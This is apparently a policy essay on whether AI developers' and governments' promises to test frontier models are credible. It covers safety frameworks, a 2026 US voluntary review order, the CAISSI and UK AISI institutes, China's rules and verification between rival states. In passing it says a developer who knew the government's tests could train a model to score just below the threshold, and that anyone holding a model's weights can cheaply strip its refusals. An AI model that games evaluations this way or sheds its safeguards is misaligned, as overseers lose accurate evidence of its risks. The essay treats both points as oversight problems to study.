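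The experts concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own when a model approached certain limits. All four could still test every model as promised, but a bad result would now be less likely to make them pause.

A grade for a whole company can also hide differences between its releases. For an individual model, an outsider could ask whether the developer published a system card when it announced the model, whether it named an outside tester, and whether the tester published its own findings. Claude Mythos Preview does well on these questions, since both Anthropic and UK AISI published their findings. xAI did not publish a system card when it announced Grok 4. Answering these questions for every major release would show whether a company publishes less when it is in a hurry, which average grades cannot show.

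### Whether signing predicted testing

All sixteen companies in the White House study signed the same commitments, yet their scores for red-teaming ranged from zero to full marks. An outsider who knew that a company had signed could therefore infer almost nothing about how much evidence of testing it would publish. This looks like the pooling outcome in the signalling model. But the study includes no company that didn't sign, so it cannot show whether the companies would have tested less if they had never signed.

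The Index allows a very small comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. Mistral and Z.ai signed but got an F for risk assessment, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a safety framework by June 2026, more than a year after it was due. The other five signatories did better, but they include the richest and best-known developers in the group, and those companies might have tested their models even without signing.

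In December 2024, Alibaba and DeepSeek also signed the Chinese industry's own promise to red-team their models, so they are poor examples of companies that have promised nothing.

Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the framework ratings, so their scores can be compared to see whether companies that promise more also test more.

| Company | Public evidence of red-teaming by the end of 2024, from Wang and colleagues | Strength of safety framework, from Stelling and colleagues |
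|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Google | 67% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 18% |
| Amazon | 33% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 67% | 16% |
| Cohere | 33% | 8% |

Companies with stronger frameworks had generally published more evidence of red-teaming, with Nvidia the main exception. The details of a company's promise may therefore be informative about its testing, even if its signature alone is not.

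However, the promises may not have led to the testing. Companies that already tested a lot may have found it easier to promise a lot. The evidence of red-teaming dates from 2023 and 2024, whereas the researchers rated later versions of at least some frameworks, such as Anthropic's from May 2025. The order isn't entirely clear, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI also had earlier frameworks in 2024. Both studies also favour companies that write detailed public documents, which could produce the pattern even if all eight companies tested equally well.

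An outsider comparing Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks would probably have guessed wrong about which company tested more. Meta's framework scored one point higher, partly because Meta committed more firmly to monitoring models after release. But in the Index, experts gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+.

A proper study would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after the promise. It would need evidence of testing that both groups had to publish, like the emissions reports in the studies of Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment and explain what they changed because of it. These reports would help, but companies that had promised nothing would have no reason to write them.

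California's SB 53 may provide some of the missing evidence, because it requires large developers to publish risk summaries whether or not they have signed a voluntary promise. Researchers could compare the summaries from the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 with those from Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, if all eight release models covered by the law.

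Even this comparison would be fragile because there are so few companies. Suppose that six of the eight improved their testing after the Accord, and that these were exactly the six signatories. Chance alone would produce this match only once in 28 times. But if one signatory failed to improve and one of the other two companies improved, chance alone would produce a match at least as good nearly half the time.

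## Promises by governments, and whether other governments can believe them

A company that breaks its promise to test may have to answer to a court or a regulator, but a government that breaks a promise to other governments rarely faces anything similar, because no higher authority can force it to comply. A government can also repeal the law behind a promise or replace the officials who made it.

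Britain promised at Bletchley to test companies' models. A government can also promise to make companies submit to tests, which takes a law and the will to enforce it, or to test the AI systems its own armed forces and agencies use. Other governments can easily find out whether a country has passed a testing law, but they are much less likely to find out whether an intelligence agency tested a new system before using it.

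### Why states usually keep their treaties

States keep most of their promises to one another. In the early 1990s, scholars of the "managerial school" pointed out that states did so even though hardly anyone punished violations, and concluded that helping states comply would usually achieve more than threatening them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted most of these facts in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), but they rejected the conclusion. They argued that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance with such treaties does not show whether states would comply with a demanding one. Their evidence came from agreements on arms, trade and the environment. Where states did break the rules, self-interest and enforcement both played a significant part.

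Suppose a state loses 5 by keeping a treaty, and cheating carries a 30% chance of a penalty of 20. It would lose 6 on average by cheating, so it complies. If it lost 50 by keeping a more demanding treaty, and the chance and size of the penalty stayed the same, it would be better off by 44 on average if it cheated. An observer who had seen only the first treaty might wrongly conclude that the penalty was large enough to deter cheating on both.

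Scholars later debated whether treaties change how states behave or merely attract states already willing to comply. Beth Simmons studied a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). Members could delay accepting Article VIII of the IMF's agreement indefinitely, but those that accepted it promised not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions. Simmons found that governments that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions, and that they complied more when other countries in their region did. She thought they were protecting their reputation in competitive markets, since the IMF put little open pressure on them.

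Jana von Stein reanalysed the case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Governments that already intend to keep payments free are more likely to accept the rule, and a researcher can't observe all their reasons. Using a statistical model that allowed for these unobserved reasons, von Stein found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both attract willing states and make them more likely to comply. They matched countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that hadn't, and found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate.

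If von Stein is right, the IMF promise separated states that would comply from those that wouldn't, although it barely changed what either group did. Most AI promises have failed to separate states in this way. Doing so would help a government decide whom to trust. But the IMF publishes a yearly report on its members' restrictions, so a state that signed insincerely would soon have been found out. Nobody publishes anything similar about governments' AI tests.

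### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), the order that set up the American voluntary scheme. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The order's text is looser than most descriptions of it.

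Under the order, a developer may give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days". This is a maximum, so one day's access would meet the terms. The 90 days in the May draft were also a maximum, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as coming before the model's release. The public may get the model much later, possibly in a different version from the one the government tested.

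The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials measure those abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A model that was dangerous only because it could help somebody make a biological weapon would presumably fall outside the scheme.

The government promised very little in return. Agencies had to create the tests and the framework, but they don't have to finish testing a model before its release, and they share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Nobody can sue the government for failing to test, because the order creates no enforceable rights. The order also doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals, so it gives officials no power to stop a release. By the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, this is a shallow promise, and the government could keep it while doing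 almost no testing.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor reported that they had yet to see the details just before a White House briefing, so the final version may have been new to them.

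The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News. Neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. The Associated Press and Reuters both reported on the government's testing centre in October and November without saying whether the framework had been published, so it was probably still confidential in early November.

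Sam Altman chose to tell Axios that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for government review and that the process was "productive". Outsiders can't tell from his statement how long the government had the model or what it found. If another developer said nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had refused to submit its model.

Secrecy rules give developers a good reason to stay silent, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from their silence. If 81% of developers had such a reason in the earlier disclosure example, outsiders would estimate a silent developer's score at about 47, only slightly below the average of 50. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell an administration that tested every model thoroughly from one that let most of them through unexamined.

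### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models, used to publish its assessments. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while agencies carried out the June order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. White House officials also made it take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though the announcement later appeared on NIST's website under the centre's new name.

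The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. A former Anthropic researcher took the job in April, and the White House asked him to resign within days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In October, a White House official told The Information that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making. On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two unnamed former government officials as saying that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally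 to a White House office, in a story carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the new arrangement doesn't by itself make any test less accurate. But it matters to outsiders, who need some reason to think they would hear about a bad result. The White House wants American companies to release new models quickly, and it now has more control over the people who might find a problem. The centre's public reports would have been some protection against findings being altered or muted, but it had stopped issuing them.

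The British institute does the same kind of work with more money and in public.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million, going by the Associated Press's comparison |
| Published results | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues to publish evaluations of some models |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Position in government | Part of the Commerce Department, with staff also reporting informally to the White House | Part of a government department |

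UK AISI isn't independent of ministers either, and it chooses which evaluations to publish. But its report on Claude Mythos Preview included the number of attempts, the success rate and the limits of the simulation. Another government with access to the model could run similar tests and compare the results, which it can't do with an American assessment it has never seen.

### Who tests first

A government also needs access to companies' models to keep a promise to test them. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although the 2024 dispute suggests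 otherwise.

On 24 September, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

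UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the official's account if the Americans tested Astra first. OpenAI had submitted the model to them.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Reuters relayed the news, which the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but received no immediate response from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

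Britain had kept the promise it made at Bletchley to build a capable testing institute, but for a few weeks it could not be sure of testing the most important models. Any country that promises to test American models likewise needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's. The administration changed its mind in less than three weeks, and it could do so again.

The American request was reasonable in one respect, because if a model can find weaknesses in government computers, the government has good reason to fix them before more people get the model. A short head start would do little harm if the British still had time to test, but they would have none if American officials used all the time before a release. Other countries would then lose a second opinion from a government that has less to gain from the success of American companies, and that opinion is especially valuable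 while the American one is secret.

### The case for a secret and voluntary scheme

The administration made the scheme voluntary mainly to avoid delays. The president called off an earlier signing of the order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported. The order attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could delay new models no matter who ran it.

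The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a more developed case for voluntary promises in its comments on the White House Accord. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too detailed and can become outdated, whereas companies can adapt a promise as the technology changes. If a company breaks a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish it. This argument suits the Accord better than the June scheme, because if a company had never said that it took part in a government review, the commission would struggle to show that it had misled the public about its part.

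The reasons for keeping the tests secret mostly concern national security. Anyone who knew exactly which tests the government used would learn something about the attacks it feared. A developer who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. A test can also uncover a weakness that users haven't yet repaired, like the one OpenAI found in Brotli.

These are good reasons to keep test questions and unrepaired weaknesses secret, but not the whole framework. On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the president to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), concedes that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions". The organisers call the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment, and they want Congress to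 see it before writing its own law.

Secrecy may also help the largest companies. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House previewed the framework to a selected group that left out most smaller and open-source developers. Developers outside the group have to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

Other critics object that the arrangement is voluntary. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", in a statement quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, said that the Biden administration had known pledges would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Sanger (2026),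 in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, adds that companies need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it runs.

The government could answer many of these complaints without helping attackers. It could publish how many models it had tested, how long it had each one, whether it tested the final version and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The administration took a small step towards compulsory reporting on 9 October, when its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, said that developers must report security incidents. Outsiders could learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but not whether anyone had tested the model before release. The force is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by about the beginning of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline that Crowell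 & Moring describe.

### What China has promised

China requires more of its companies than the US government does, but the tests it requires mostly cover different things. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under a technical standard from February 2024, for example, a developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Much of this concerns political content, discrimination and similar matters, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

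China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that frontier developers have a special responsibility for safety, including through testing. It was not among the ten countries that backed a separate statement on testing. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country offered the other a way to check that it was keeping to the agreement.

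The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Talking doesn't oblige either country to test anything, and each would have reason to sound careful whether or not it was being careful. But Patell and Guest, writing on what diplomacy between AI rivals could achieve, think talking has some value. Officials who meet regularly learn a little about the other side's priorities from what it keeps raising, and they can find out whether it believes their assurances. They also need somewhere to negotiate before either side can agree to inspections.

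### What one state could show another

Patell and Guest study a promise that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. A rival that doubted this promise might attack first. Such a promise is harder to make believable than a promise to test AI systems.

Spending money it can't get back would do little to make the United States' promises credible, because an aggressive state would be willing to spend more than a restrained one. Suppose avoiding an early attack is worth 100 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gains the same 100, plus another 200 from dominating its rivals later. The restrained state would not pay 150 to avoid the attack, but the aggressive state would, and would still gain 150 overall. A promise to keep paying in future has the same defect, because the aggressive state can treat the payments as the price of being left alone until it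 is ready.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, but in this example it would have to be greater than 200. The penalty from public embarrassment probably wouldn't be that large, since American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country stronger. Other states normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them might no longer need their cooperation.

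Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state recovers by keeping its word. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. With 250 at stake, the aggressive state in the example would end up 50 worse off by attacking. The assets would have to be held by a party that the United States could not overpower. The sum might also seem trivial if AI made the country vastly richer.

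Like companies, governments can change, so a rival may believe the current president and still worry about the next one. The problem is at least as serious for governments because they change hands more predictably than companies do.

A state could avoid some of this by giving up the ability to break its promise, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help design certain weapons. Patell and Guest think such a guarantee would completely reassure a rival that was sure it existed, but they doubt anyone can currently provide one. Refusals are unreliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove them. A harmless-looking system could also help with ordinary research that led to a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Hardware that restricts what AI can do might take several more years to develop.

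A rival would also have to check that the systems it knew about had these limits and that there were no others. It could perhaps test the known systems, but to rule out secret ones, it might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States could hardly make restraint credible if everyone were certain it would gain overwhelming power, though several measures combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. They are more optimistic about realistic conditions, in which rivals don't know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or how long it would last. A rival then needs only enough reassurance to keep it from starting a war.

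A promise to test AI systems should be easier to make credible than a promise not to dominate the world, because a state gains much less by breaking it. But it also addresses fewer of other governments' concerns. A thorough test can show that a system obeys its operators and is unlikely to cause an accident. If the operators are hostile, their rivals may worry more about a system that works properly than about one that doesn't.

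### Military and intelligence systems

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the 2024 presidential election, Brundage wants outsiders to have high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves steal its technology, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that it isn't planning to harm anyone, and that they would notice in time if its plans changed. He thought no pre-release test of a company's model had come close to this standard.

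Governments will find it hard to check one another's promises to test AI systems, because the same system can do harmless and harmful work, and because the evidence may expose secrets. Volkswagen deceived inspectors about its cars' emissions, even though cars have a much narrower purpose than AI. But Brundage doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Rival states have inspected one another's nuclear weapon sites, and inspectors regularly visit chemical factories without giving away trade secrets. Advanced AI also needs large amounts of computing power, which outsiders can try to track.

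Promises to test military and intelligence AI systems are especially hard for other governments to check. These systems aren't sold to the public, so there are no customers to notice faults and no system card to compare with their experience. Test results that would reassure a rival might also help it defeat the system. An inspector could count missiles and recount them a year later, but a government could alter an AI system an hour after the inspector left. Brundage knew of no public evaluation of a military AI system.

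Tests of commercial models don't cover the versions that governments may adapt for secret use. The US military has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Foreign governments may assume that a company works closely with its government even when it doesn't. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

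Brundage suggests that armed forces might eventually test each other's AI systems. He is encouraged by the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether they could verify compliance with a treaty. He would start with companies' systems, where the secrets are less dangerous, and use neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without revealing all the evidence. He also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example by reporting that a laboratory showed auditors the wrong model or that an army secretly removed human control over lethal decisions.

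A whistleblower in a military programme would take much greater risks than one at a company, and might face prosecution for revealing secrets. Some governments may also not want to reassure their rivals. A state that relies on fear to deter an attack has a reason to let others think its AI is more dangerous than it is, and a published test could correct that impression.
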